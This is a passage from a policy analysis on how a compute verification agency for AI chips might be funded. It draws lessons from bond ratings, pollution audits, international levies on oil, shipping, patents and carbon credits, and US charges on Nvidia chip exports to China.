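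The repeat measurements alone might have been enough to deter lying. Suppose an auditor gains $300 in future business by hiding a violation and loses $2,000 of work if caught. With a one in five chance of a repeat measurement, lying costs $400 on average, which is more than the auditor gains, even if the factory chose and paid the auditor. But an auditor whose fee doesn't cover a real measurement may invent the numbers however often someone checks, because doing the job properly would mean losing money.

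Outside testing of AI models today is closer to Gujarat's old system than to the NRC's, since developers often select and pay the firms that test their models. A compute agency with its own inspectors would avoid most of this conflict of interest, but it might still hire contractors to test chips or service sensors. If it let each operator choose from an approved list, the contractors would compete to be easy to work with.

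### Bond ratings after the borrower began to pay

Credit rating agencies changed who paid them, while much else about their work stayed the same. When a company borrows by selling bonds, a rating agency grades how likely it is to repay, and a better grade lets the company borrow at lower interest. Until the 1970s, the agencies sold their ratings to investors by subscription. Jiang and colleagues recount that Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

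*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the grades that S&P and Moody's gave to the same bonds. While investors still paid S&P and issuers already paid Moody's, S&P's grades were lower. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

Moody's serves as the benchmark because its method of payment did not change in 1974. Suppose that, on a numerical scale, Moody's gave a certain type of bond an average grade of 10 before S&P's switch, and S&P gave it 9.5. If the economy then improved and every borrower became safer, both averages would rise and S&P's would stay half a point lower. If S&P's average caught up with Moody's, something other than the economy must have caused it.

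Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's grades rose only where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. These were bonds from which it could expect larger fees, and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had the most use for a generous grade. A harmless cause, such as better methods or a move closer to its main competitor, should have raised S&P's grades for all kinds of bonds.

This is good evidence that the new arrangement affected ratings, but it doesn't prove that S&P's earlier grades were the accurate ones, because S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying. The switch also gave individual customers more power over S&P. An investor who disliked a rating could only cancel one of many subscriptions, while an issuer could take its next bond, along with the whole fee, to another agency. Issuers therefore began paying S&P, deciding whether to hire it and being able to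 stop paying it on the same date.

Having investors pay for ratings again might not solve the problem either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules let some investors hold less capital against better-rated bonds, so they may want risky, profitable bonds to get good ratings. The paper is an unpublished draft about one small agency, but its point that any payer may prefer a particular result is plausible.

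If governments rather than companies paid for compute verification, they too might want lenient reports on their own data centres, and severe ones on their rivals'.

### Which power matters most

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Who sets the fee | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Licensed companies, with some tax money | The NRC | The NRC, under rules in law | Congress |
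| FDA drug reviews | Drug companies and taxpayers | The FDA | Congress, after the FDA and industry negotiate | Congress, every five years |
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The factory and the auditor | The factory |
| Gujarat, trial rules | A central pool | A lottery | The trial's organisers | The trial's organisers |
| S&P before 1974 | Investors | Each investor, by subscribing | S&P | Investors, one subscription at a time |
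| S&P from 1974 | The bond issuer | The bond issuer | S&P | The bond issuer |

None of the studies isolates the effect of one of the four powers. The Gujarat trial took all four away from the factory and added repeat measurements. The S&P study covers payment, choice and the ability to leave, but not who sets the fee, because S&P set its own prices throughout. The research on FDA deadlines covers the terms attached to a fee. There is no comparable study of the NRC, so its fee rule shows only that a regulator can collect more than $800 million a year from companies without giving them a choice of inspector.

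A company's power to choose and drop its inspector is probably the most dangerous feature of these arrangements. It lets the company reward a lenient inspector and punish a strict one, which the NRC's licensees cannot do even though they fund most of its budget. In both cases with clear evidence of flattering results, the Gujarat audits and S&P's ratings, the customer could hire a competitor. This conclusion is an inference from how the arrangements work, and a trial that changed only who pays could overturn it.

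Influence over the fee works more slowly and is harder to detect. Drug companies have never needed to threaten an individual reviewer, because every five years they help set the FDA's performance goals. This is close to regulatory capture, although patients have also benefited from many of the results. A compute agency could reduce this influence by calculating fees with a fixed formula, as the NRC does, and by keeping operators out of decisions about its inspection targets. It would still have to consult operators, because they know how their sites work.

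Paying would also give each operator more influence if there were very few of them. If five companies shared the assumed $200 million budget equally, each would owe $40 million, and one refusal would leave the same gap as the United States withholding four-fifths of its dues on the IAEA's scale. A national government can fine a company or suspend its licence, which nobody can do to the United States. But the agency would depend on that government to act, perhaps against the country's most valuable company.

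Gujarat's repeat measurements are easier to copy, and they work no matter who pays. Suppose a compute agency spent half of its $200 million annual budget on site inspections and had a separate team repeat a random 20% of them in full. The second team would cost about $20 million a year, or less if it repeated only the measurements that were easiest to fake.

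## International levies on oil, shipping, patents and carbon credits

The NRC can make reactor owners pay because it can revoke their licences. International bodies can't do that to companies, but a few still get most of their money from them. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) bill oil importers by the tonne. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, charges people who want patents in several countries. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a UN scheme that gave companies in poorer countries credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, charged a fee for every credit.

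The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, collects dues from governments, as the IAEA does, but bases them mainly on the size of each country's merchant fleet. In 2025 the IMO came close to adopting a charge on ships' emissions, and its members have been arguing over the charge since.

| Charge | Who measures the base | Who collects | Who sets the rate | What happens to non-payers |
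|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution levy | Governments, which report each company's oil | The IOPC Funds, from companies | Member states, every year | Interest and court action |
| IMO dues | Ship registries, which record tonnage | The IMO, from governments | The IMO's Assembly of member states | Loss of vote after a year |
| WIPO patent fee | The patent office that receives the application | The same office, which passes the money on | States in the patent treaty | The application lapses |
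| CDM charge | Private auditors, checked by the CDM's board | The UN climate secretariat | Governments in the Kyoto Protocol | No credits |
| Proposed IMO emissions charge | Ship operators, checked by the ship's flag state | A new IMO fund | The IMO's environment committee | The ship loses its certificate and ports can detain it |

### An oil levy that starts from the bill

When a tanker spills oil, its owner and insurer pay for the damage up to a limit. If that isn't enough, the IOPC Funds compensate the victims. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a calendar year, according to IOPC Funds (2025). Oil counts each time it comes ashore, so a tonne unloaded at one port and then shipped to another counts twice. Companies under common control must combine their totals, which stops them from splitting up to stay below the threshold.

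Member states decide each year how much money the main fund, the 1992 Fund, needs. The fund divides that sum by the total tonnes of oil that contributors received to set a rate per tonne. In November 2025, members agreed to raise £8 million for running costs and smaller claims. Contributors had received 1,445,223,684 tonnes in 2024, so the rate was £0.0055355 per tonne.

Large spills have their own levies, based on the oil each company received in the year before the spill, so a company cannot reduce its share by importing less afterwards. The table shows the bill for an imaginary refiner that received 10 million tonnes in every relevant year.

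| Levy due by 1 March 2026 | Total | Year of oil | Rate per tonne | Refiner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Fund | £8.0 million | 2024 | £0.0055355 | £55,355 |
| Bow Jubail, Rotterdam, 2018 | £6.5 million | 2017 | £0.0042006 | £42,006 |
| Princess Empress, Philippines, 2023 | £5.0 million | 2022 | £0.0034586 | £34,586 |
| Marine Honour, Singapore, 2024 | £15.0 million | 2023 | £0.0104126 | £104,126 |
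| Total | £34.5 million | | £0.0236073 | £236,073 |

Assuming an oil price of £400 a tonne, the refiner pays about 0.006% of the value of its oil. The levy is low because a modest sum is spread over more than a billion tonnes.

It also protects the fund from a fall in trade. If contributors received a fifth less oil, the fund would still raise its £8 million by increasing the rate from £0.0055 to £0.0069. The remaining payers would cover the shortfall, as reactor owners do when the NRC has fewer reactors to charge, but here the increase would be barely noticeable.

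The levies vary widely from year to year. The General Fund required no contributions in 1999, 2005, 2009 or 2020, while the wreck of the tanker Prestige off Spain led to a single instalment of £75 million, due in March 2004. Members also return any surplus. They levied £118 million for the Erika spill of 1999 and later paid back £51.2 million. This flexibility suits compensation, because nobody can predict when the next claims will come. An inspectorate's costs are about the same every year, and the fund's closest equivalent is its administrative budget, which is only £5.9 million for 2026.

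A smaller Supplementary Fund offers extra cover to states that want it. Its dominant payer was Japan, which reported 31.64% of the oil in 2006. A temporary rule capped any one country's contributions at 20% of the total, so companies in other countries paid 17% more per tonne than they would have without it. The cap lapsed once members together reported more than a billion tonnes.

### Missing reports and unpaid invoices

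By November 2025, companies had paid 99.58% of all the levies the 1992 Fund had ever imposed, according to IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025). The Fund's published levies total about £745 million, excluding the latest round, so only about £3 million was unpaid.

That rate overstates how well the system works, because the fund can only invoice companies it knows about. Thirty member states had missing oil reports, and eight of them had been behind for five years or more. Governments gain little by reporting, since a report only leads to invoices for their own companies. When Panama and Senegal completed their overdue reports, the fund billed companies in both countries. The missing money may still be small if most of the states with missing reports import little oil. The fund also adds estimates for missing reports when it calculates its rates.

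The fund has some leverage over governments that don't report, because it can defer paying their own claims if they ever need compensation. In November 2025 members tightened the rules for cases where a missing report causes the fund to lose money, which its director said mainly meant contributions it should have received. One delegation objected that the treaties don't allow the fund to defer valid claims. Another worried about developing countries and small islands that need compensation quickly. The majority supported the change, but members agreed to decide each case separately.

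Companies that receive an invoice and don't pay owe interest, and the fund can take them to court. Their government is not liable unless it has volunteered to be. Iran says its contributor has tried to pay but sanctions prevent banks from transferring the money. The fund stopped charging interest, and Iran has suggested paying through the UN Development Programme, which has working accounts in the country. A levy can therefore go uncollected even when the company is willing to pay.

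The Supplementary Fund is stricter and charges every member for at least one million tonnes of oil. If a member's companies received less, its government pays for the difference. In November 2025 the fund had no unpaid contributions, and only one member had a report missing.

Measurement can also delay a levy for decades. In 1996, states agreed on a treaty to create a similar fund for spills of chemicals and gas. It will take effect on 29 November 2027, according to Marine Link's *IMO treaty on Hazardous and Noxious Cargo to Enter into Force* (2026). The treaty needed 12 member states and reports of at least 40 million tonnes of cargo that would be subject to the levy. It met both conditions only in May 2026, after Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had ratified it.

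### Shipping dues that follow the fleet

The IMO shares out a fixed budget too, but among governments. IMO's *Apportionment of Expenses Among Member States* (1991) sets out the first two parts of each state's dues. Members divide 2.94% of the total equally. They then pay a basic amount that rises in steps with their UN rate. Tonnage settles the rest:

State's dues = equal share + basic amount + (state's tonnage ÷ all members' tonnage) × the remainder

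Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) owe £38.081 million for 2026, according to Marine Link. The part split equally among members is only about £6,300 each. Liberia's bill was £5,946,633, or 15.6% of all dues, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Pays £5.95 Million to Imo, Remains Largest Funder*. Liberia pays the most because it has the largest ship registry. It is also one of the world's poorest countries, and at the lowest UN rate it would owe the IAEA about €4,400.

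Other large flag states are in a similar position. UN Trade and Development put Liberia at roughly 17% of the world fleet by carrying capacity in 2024, Panama at 16% and the Marshall Islands at 13%. If all three pay in proportion to their fleets, Panama owes about £5.6 million and the Marshall Islands about £4.5 million, and the three together pay about 42% of the IMO's dues. The ten largest flags, which also include China, Greece and Singapore, have about 70% of the fleet, according to Marine Link's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026).

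Shipowners ultimately provide much of this money, because they pay registries for the right to fly a member state's flag. A shipowner in Athens or Hamburg can register a ship in Liberia without sending it there. If the ship moves to another member's flag, that member becomes responsible for the dues on it, and the IMO's total income stays the same.

The IMO collected 99.10% of its dues in 2025 and has collected more than 95% in each of the past ten years, according to its *Financial Report and Audited Financial Statements*. One likely reason is that the United States, with a small fleet under its own flag, owes only a few per cent of the total. Late American payments have caused serious trouble at the IAEA and the OPCW, but would do much less damage at the IMO. Large flag states also have a commercial reason to pay, since shipowners want a registry in good standing at the IMO.

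A member also loses its vote sooner, after one year in arrears instead of two, under a rule quoted in the IMO's *Arrears of Contributions* (1991). Partial payment can be enough for a member to keep its vote. Russia paid everything due before 2024 and part of its dues for 2025, and the IMO decided that the penalty did not apply, according to Lloyd's List.

Charging by fleet size might give shipping interests too much influence. Hemmings argues in *And we want the IMO to solve climate change?* that this basis for funding and governance weakens the IMO's response to climate change. He points out that the six largest flags had more than half the world's tonnage but 0.5% of its economic output. However, the largest payers were at one point willing to tax their own customers. Seven flag states with about 58.4% of the fleet, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, were among 47 countries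 that proposed a flat charge on ships' emissions (Shipping Australia, 2025).

The states with the largest fleets also cannot outvote everyone else, because each party to the IMO's pollution treaty has one vote and amendments need two-thirds of those present and voting. Tonnage matters more after the vote, when parties with half the world's fleet can object and stop an amendment from taking effect. The treaty gives them this power, so they would keep it if the IMO charged dues by national income.

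### Patent fees at WIPO

WIPO gets about 95% of its income from fees, and roughly three-quarters from a single service under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor file one application and later ask for patents in more than 150 countries. The basic fee is 1,330 Swiss francs, with extra charges for long applications and discounts for online filing and for individuals from poorer countries. Inventors filed about 274,000 applications in 2024. At the basic fee, those would bring in about 364 million francs.

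An applicant who doesn't pay gets a reminder and a surcharge, and loses the application if the fees remain unpaid. WIPO rarely has trouble collecting because each applicant is buying something useful that the patent offices can withhold from that applicant alone. Free-riding, which is a problem for arms inspection, is therefore rare.

Governments still pay dues to WIPO, but these cover less than 5% of its budget. The United States pays about 1.14 million francs a year, or around a quarter of 1% of WIPO's income, compared with 25% of the IAEA's dues. In 2012 members of Congress were furious that WIPO had sent computers to North Korea and Iran, but they had little financial leverage over it. Congress later made 15% of American dues to UN agencies conditional on the agencies protecting whistleblowers, which put about 171,000 francs a year at risk for WIPO.

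WIPO's income from patent fees is also unusually steady. International patent applications have fallen in only two years since the system began in 1978, by about 5% in 2009 and 2% in 2023. WIPO still aims to hold enough in reserve to cover six months of spending, while the reserve under discussion at the IAEA would cover one month.

### When nobody wanted the credits

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) also charged for carbon credits, which its customers wanted at first but later stopped wanting. A company that built a wind farm in India, for example, could earn one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it prevented and sell it to a European factory that had to meet an emissions limit. Before releasing the credits, the CDM's regulator collected 10 cents for each of the first 15,000 in a year and 20 cents for each one after that. Projects in the least developed countries were exempt.

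A project with 100,000 credits a year paid $0.10 each on 15,000 of them and $0.20 each on the other 85,000, for a total of $18,500. In 2008, when a credit might sell for about $20, that was 0.9% of the credits' value. In 2013 credits sold for around 50 cents or less, and at 50 cents the same charge was 37% of their value.

The price collapsed because the CDM depended heavily on one buyer. The European Union let its companies use these credits to meet their emissions limits, but for projects registered after 2012 it accepted only credits from the least developed countries. Recession had also left European companies with plenty of permits. Some project owners stopped claiming credits they had earned, because paying an auditor to confirm them cost more than the credits were worth.

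The regulator issued about 340 million credits in 2012 and about 100 million in 2014. At a fixed charge of 20 cents each, its maximum income would have fallen from $68 million to $20 million. Under the oil levy, the rate would have risen as volume fell, but that would hardly have worked here, because a higher charge on a 50-cent credit would have driven away even more sellers.

The regulator kept operating on savings from the boom. Developers had rushed to register thousands of projects before the European deadline, paying part of the charge in advance. The board set aside a $45 million reserve and cut spending as work declined. Money was still left after most of the demand had gone, and in 2021 governments moved $30 million of it to a new carbon market under the Paris Agreement.

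The CDM's second charge, which did worse than the first, took 2% of most projects' credits for the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change. The fund received 2,000 credits from a project with 100,000, and those 2,000 were worth $40,000 at $20 each but $1,000 at 50 cents. As credit prices and volumes fell, the fund's income shrank and it came to rely on government donations.

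### Whether volume changed their behaviour

WIPO earned more when it handled more patent applications, and the CDM earned more when it issued more credits, which could have made both reluctant to turn business away. The risk was greater at the CDM because its board decided how many credits a project received. National offices decide whether to grant a patent, and WIPO collects its fee whatever they decide.

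The CDM approved many doubtful projects. In 2016 Cames and colleagues at the Öko-Institut, a German research group, estimated that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to have cut emissions beyond what would have happened anyway. The regulator earned money on every credit, which could explain these approvals, but there are other explanations. Developers chose and paid the auditors who checked their projects, much as the factories in Gujarat did. Host governments wanted the investment and buyers wanted cheap credits, so the board would have been under pressure to approve projects even if taxpayers had funded it.

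In one case the board acted against its own income. Factories that made refrigerants earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas that the CDM's rules counted as 11,700 times as harmful as carbon dioxide. Destroying one tonne produced 11,700 credits and up to $2,340 for the regulator. These factories were among the CDM's largest sources of credits. In 2010 campaigners presented evidence that some of them were producing extra waste gas in order to destroy it. The board held up some of their credits and tightened the rules the following year. Between 2008 and 2010 it also temporarily suspended several of the largest audit firms, which slowed approvals.

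The effect on promotion is easier to see. As credit prices fell, the board set up an independent panel on the CDM's future, and in 2012 the panel urged governments to consider a fund that would buy up credits. In 2015 the UN opened a website where the public could buy and cancel credits. Promoting credits was an odd job for the board, which also decided whether they were genuine. But governments wanted the CDM to succeed, so the need for income may not have been the only reason for the promotion.

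Developing countries have made a similar complaint about WIPO. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil led a group that wanted it to stop treating stronger patent protection as good in itself, and in 2007 members adopted 45 recommendations in response. WIPO has a financial reason to favour patents because it relies on patent application fees. But its founding treaty also requires it to promote intellectual property, and would do so even if governments paid for everything. The record doesn't show how much each of these has influenced WIPO.

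### The fight over shipping emissions

The IMO's proposed emissions charge would have raised far more than any of these bodies collect. It was part of the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to end shipping's net greenhouse gas emissions by about 2050. The plan covered ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85% of shipping's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

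Island states had wanted a flat charge on every tonne of emissions. The compromise set two limits on emissions per unit of fuel energy, which in 2028 would be 4% and 17% below the 2008 average. A ship would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the looser limit and $100 for each tonne between the two limits.

Suppose a ship burns about 10,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel oil, which causes 37,300 tonnes of emissions, and its fuel is as dirty as the 2008 average. The first 4% of those emissions, or 1,492 tonnes, would cost about $567,000. The next 13%, or 4,849 tonnes, would cost about $485,000, bringing the total to a little over $1 million, or $105 per tonne of fuel. Worldwide income from these charges is commonly estimated at $10 billion a year or more, roughly two hundred times what the IMO collects in dues.

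In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the framework 63 to 16 and planned to adopt it formally that October. The United States then threatened retaliation against countries that supported it, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). President Trump called it a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and said his country would not comply. Members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year instead of voting on adoption. The delay needed only a simple majority, not the two-thirds required for adoption.

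In a March 2026 paper, the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. It argued that the rules would promote expensive fuels that shipowners cannot yet get, make existing fleets less reliable and disrupt trade. It wanted rules that allowed every fuel, including ordinary diesel. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers called for consensus and opposed punitive measures.

The companies that would pay support part of the American argument. In November nine shipping associations acknowledged that most existing ships still have no commercially viable low-emission fuel (PortNews, *Nine shipping groups seek IMO deal in London*, 2026). But they still asked governments to agree on a single worldwide system, because regional rules could otherwise charge companies twice for the same emissions. Governments were the main opponents of a global charge.

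The fund that would receive the money also faced strong opposition in September, even after changes to its design and name, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). Japan suggested letting shipowners direct their own contributions, but other delegations firmly rejected the idea. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Ghana and Togo had warned in April that the fund would collect large sums without clear rules for distributing them, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Discussions Show Good Progress Ahead of MEPC 84*.

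By late November, several delegations were also arguing that the IMO's air pollution treaty does not cover compulsory contributions, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). If they are right, a charge would need a separate treaty, which would bind only the states that joined it. The oil levy avoids this objection because its founding treaty provides for compulsory contributions.

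The committee never voted on adoption. On 3 December it approved a weaker text as a basis for further talks, according to Carbon Brief's *UPDATED* (2026). The text begins with one limit instead of two and leaves the targets open. It would let companies meet them by investing in cleaner shipping projects and keeping the returns, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate close to the talks expected most of that money to go to profitable projects, with small island states the last to benefit. This option would also give companies control over where their money goes, as IAEA donors have when they earmark their gifts.

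Carbon Brief expects ships to start complying in 2030 at the earliest. The next talks are in April 2027, and even the weaker text may not win enough votes. Tuvalu, which already regarded the original framework as a compromise, has said it may take its case to another forum, such as the International Court of Justice.

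## US charges on AI chip exports

The Trump administration opposed the IMO's charge on shipping emissions, but it has sought charges on American chip companies. In August 2025 it asked the AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD for 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. Since January 2026 it has imposed a 25% import duty on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, that pass through the United States on their way to China.

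The two charges show that a government can demand a large share of the price from a few chip sellers and keep the money for general spending. The administration did not create either charge to fund international verification, and none of the money goes to an inspectorate.

### Fifteen percent of revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. In August the administration agreed to license sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, and the companies agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales, according to Macao News' *The US announces a controversial new levy on exporters of chips* (2025). Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

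According to Capital Brief, Nvidia told investors that month that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15%, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. There was therefore no official rule on when or where to pay, or on what the money was for. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reported that Nvidia also saw a risk of litigation. *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms*, an opinion article in Reason, predicted that the money would go into a Treasury "slush fund", but cited no document that set one up.

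Nvidia later reported about $60 million in H20 revenue under these licences. A 15% share would be $9 million, but it is unclear whether the company paid it.

### A duty on chips in transit

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Trump first wanted half of Nvidia's profits from these sales. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports that Meeks was describing closed-door testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. In a statement quoted in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Meeks said Teter warned that the company had no legal way to hand over profits. The administration then settled on an import duty.

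TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia must send chips for Chinese customers through the United States because the January 2026 licensing rules require an independent laboratory there to test them first, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains. The importer owes the duty when the chips enter the country. After testing, the chips can go on to China.

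On 14 January 2026, Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips in Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register). He did so under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, public agencies and several other uses. In practice the duty applies to chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to the law firm White & Case in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

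The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund of duties that an importer can usually claim on goods it later exports. At an assumed price of $30,000, the duty on one H200 is $7,500. Under ordinary drawback rules, Nvidia could recover 99% of that when the chip left for China, leaving the government with $75 instead of the full $7,500.

The proclamation does not reserve the proceeds for any purpose. Customs duties normally go into the Treasury's general fund, and Congress decides how to spend them. A verification agency would receive a share only if Congress voted to give it one.

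### What the duty has raised

No official total for the duty appears to be public, so it has to be estimated from Nvidia's sales to China, which were tiny at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

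Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. If the duty applied to all of those chips at their sale price, it came to $600 million, three times the assumed $200 million agency budget. The duty could have been lower, because some of the chips may not have been H200s and customs officers may have accepted a value below the sale price.

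It could also be much higher. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China had not let them in. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia's reported sales cannot include most of them. If they had all passed through the United States for testing, the duty on them would have been about $4.5 billion, whether or not they ever reached a Chinese customer.

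On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before. He returned after 11 days, at Trump's urging, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In early December he told Congress that Nvidia should be able to sell to China within national security limits, but Nvidia had not announced that shipments would resume.

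The duty has no end date, but it raises nothing without shipments. Its income depended on American licences, Chinese import permission and Nvidia's willingness to sell, and losing any one was enough to stop it. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the administration also tightened its rules on chip exports to several other countries on 16 November. An inspectorate that relied on this income would have gone from a large surplus to no income within a few months.

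### The ban on export taxes

The administration needed the chips to pass through an American laboratory because the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Southern delegates insisted on the ban in 1787 because they feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax their tobacco and rice.

The government may still charge exporters for a service. The Supreme Court explained how such a charge differs from a tax on exports in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), a case about a tax that paid for dredging and maintaining harbours. Shippers owed 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The United States Shoe Corporation paid the tax on its exports and sued for a refund.

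The government called the charge a user fee, but all nine justices disagreed. A valid user fee must at least roughly match the exporter's use of the service, and a cargo's value is a poor measure of its use of a harbour. An exporter owed $1,250 on a $1 million shipment of shoes but only $12.50 on a $10,000 shipment of timber, even if the timber took up more space on a larger ship. The Court struck down the charge on exports, but importers still pay it.

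A percentage charge on chip exports would almost certainly fail the same test. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the average cost of an export-control employee at $240,000 a year, or about $133 an hour assuming 1,800 hours of work. If an official spent 100 hours checking an order for 10,000 H200s, the check would cost about $13,300, while a 25% charge on the order would be $75 million.

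Even the $13,300 would conflict with another law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. The administration could argue that the 15% was a share of later sales, not a fee for processing an application. That argument is weak if the companies had to agree to pay before they could get their licences.

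Congress could repeal the ban on licence fees with an ordinary law. The ban on export taxes would be much harder to remove because it is in the Constitution, which neither a law nor a treaty can override. An American president could therefore sign an agreement that promised a percentage levy on chip exports and still be unable to collect it.

A general tax on chips would mostly avoid the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court let the government tax cheese made for export, because the tax applied to all cheese of that kind. But in *A.G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), it struck down a sales tax on baseball equipment bound for Venezuela, because the sale was a step in exporting the goods. A tax on every advanced chip made in the United States should therefore be lawful, while a tax on chip sales would probably need an exemption for exports.

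| Charge | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| Percentage of the value of exports | Unconstitutional |
| Fee that matches the cost of checking an export | Constitutional, but the 2018 act bars it if the charge is for a licence application |
| Tax on all chips made in the country | Lawful if Congress passes it |
| Tax on all chip sales | Lawful for domestic sales, but probably not for sales that are part of an export |
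| Import duty | Lawful if Congress has authorised it |

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, which complicates each of these options. A tax on American production would miss those chips. The constitutional ban covers articles "exported from any State", so it may not apply to a charge on chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China. The administration could have used this argument to defend the 15% arrangement, but the ban on licence fees would still have been an obstacle.

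Critics can argue that the 25% duty is in effect an export tax, because the licensing rules require the chips to enter the US, the exemptions cover nearly every chip that stays, and the government refuses to refund the duty when the chips leave. The administration can respond that governments have always taxed imports, and that the importer owes this duty on arrival even if the chips never go on to China. The critics' argument seems stronger on substance, but a court may never hear it. Nvidia is the most obvious company to bring a case, and it could lose permission to sell the chips to China if it won.

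### Selling relief from security controls

Critics from both parties objected to the 15% arrangement as soon as it became public. Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called a fee for relaxing security controls "a terrible precedent". Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, said it looked like "bribery or blackmail, or both". They argue that a payment does not make a dangerous chip any safer to sell to China, and that there is no reason to demand one for a safe chip. A government that earns $7,500 from each chip it approves also has a reason to approve more.

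The administration responds that selling to China is a valuable privilege and that the public should share in the proceeds. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he promised that 25% would be paid to the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the earlier arrangement as a model, according to Gordon. Kessler also defended the exports themselves, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. Huang argues that a ban would only push China to build its own chips faster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, replies that China will build them anyway and that American chips help it in the meantime.

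There is little direct evidence that the money changed the decision. The administration approved a more powerful chip after finding a way to collect a larger share, as the critics would predict, but it had other reasons to relax the controls. A September letter from Rep. Linda Sánchez's office (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linking the return of H20 sales to a deal with China over magnets. The H200 decision also followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. A few hundred million dollars is a small sum for the Treasury, so trade policy and Huang's lobbying may have mattered more.

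Nvidia also gave $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom about a month before the H200 deal, according to Meeks. He did not produce evidence that the gift was a condition of the licences.

More evidence suggests that buyers and sellers influenced the rules. Teter testified that Kessler sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and presented their position on an interagency call, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). This is a summary by the committee's Republican majority rather than a transcript, but it is damaging to a Republican administration. Regulators often consult the companies they oversee, as the FDA does over its fees, but these conditions were supposed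 to control the Chinese companies' access to chips.

The duty did not pay for checks after delivery either. Meeks says Teter was not aware of Nvidia confirming the location of any H200 after it reached China. The American laboratory tests a chip's performance and security before shipment, so its tests cannot show who uses the chip later.

### Who would pay under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require those later checks and leave most of the cost with industry. It would make exporters of advanced chips use security measures that help show where the chips are. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the bill in 2025, and it also has Democratic sponsors. The last confirmed step was on 26 March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to send it to the full House.

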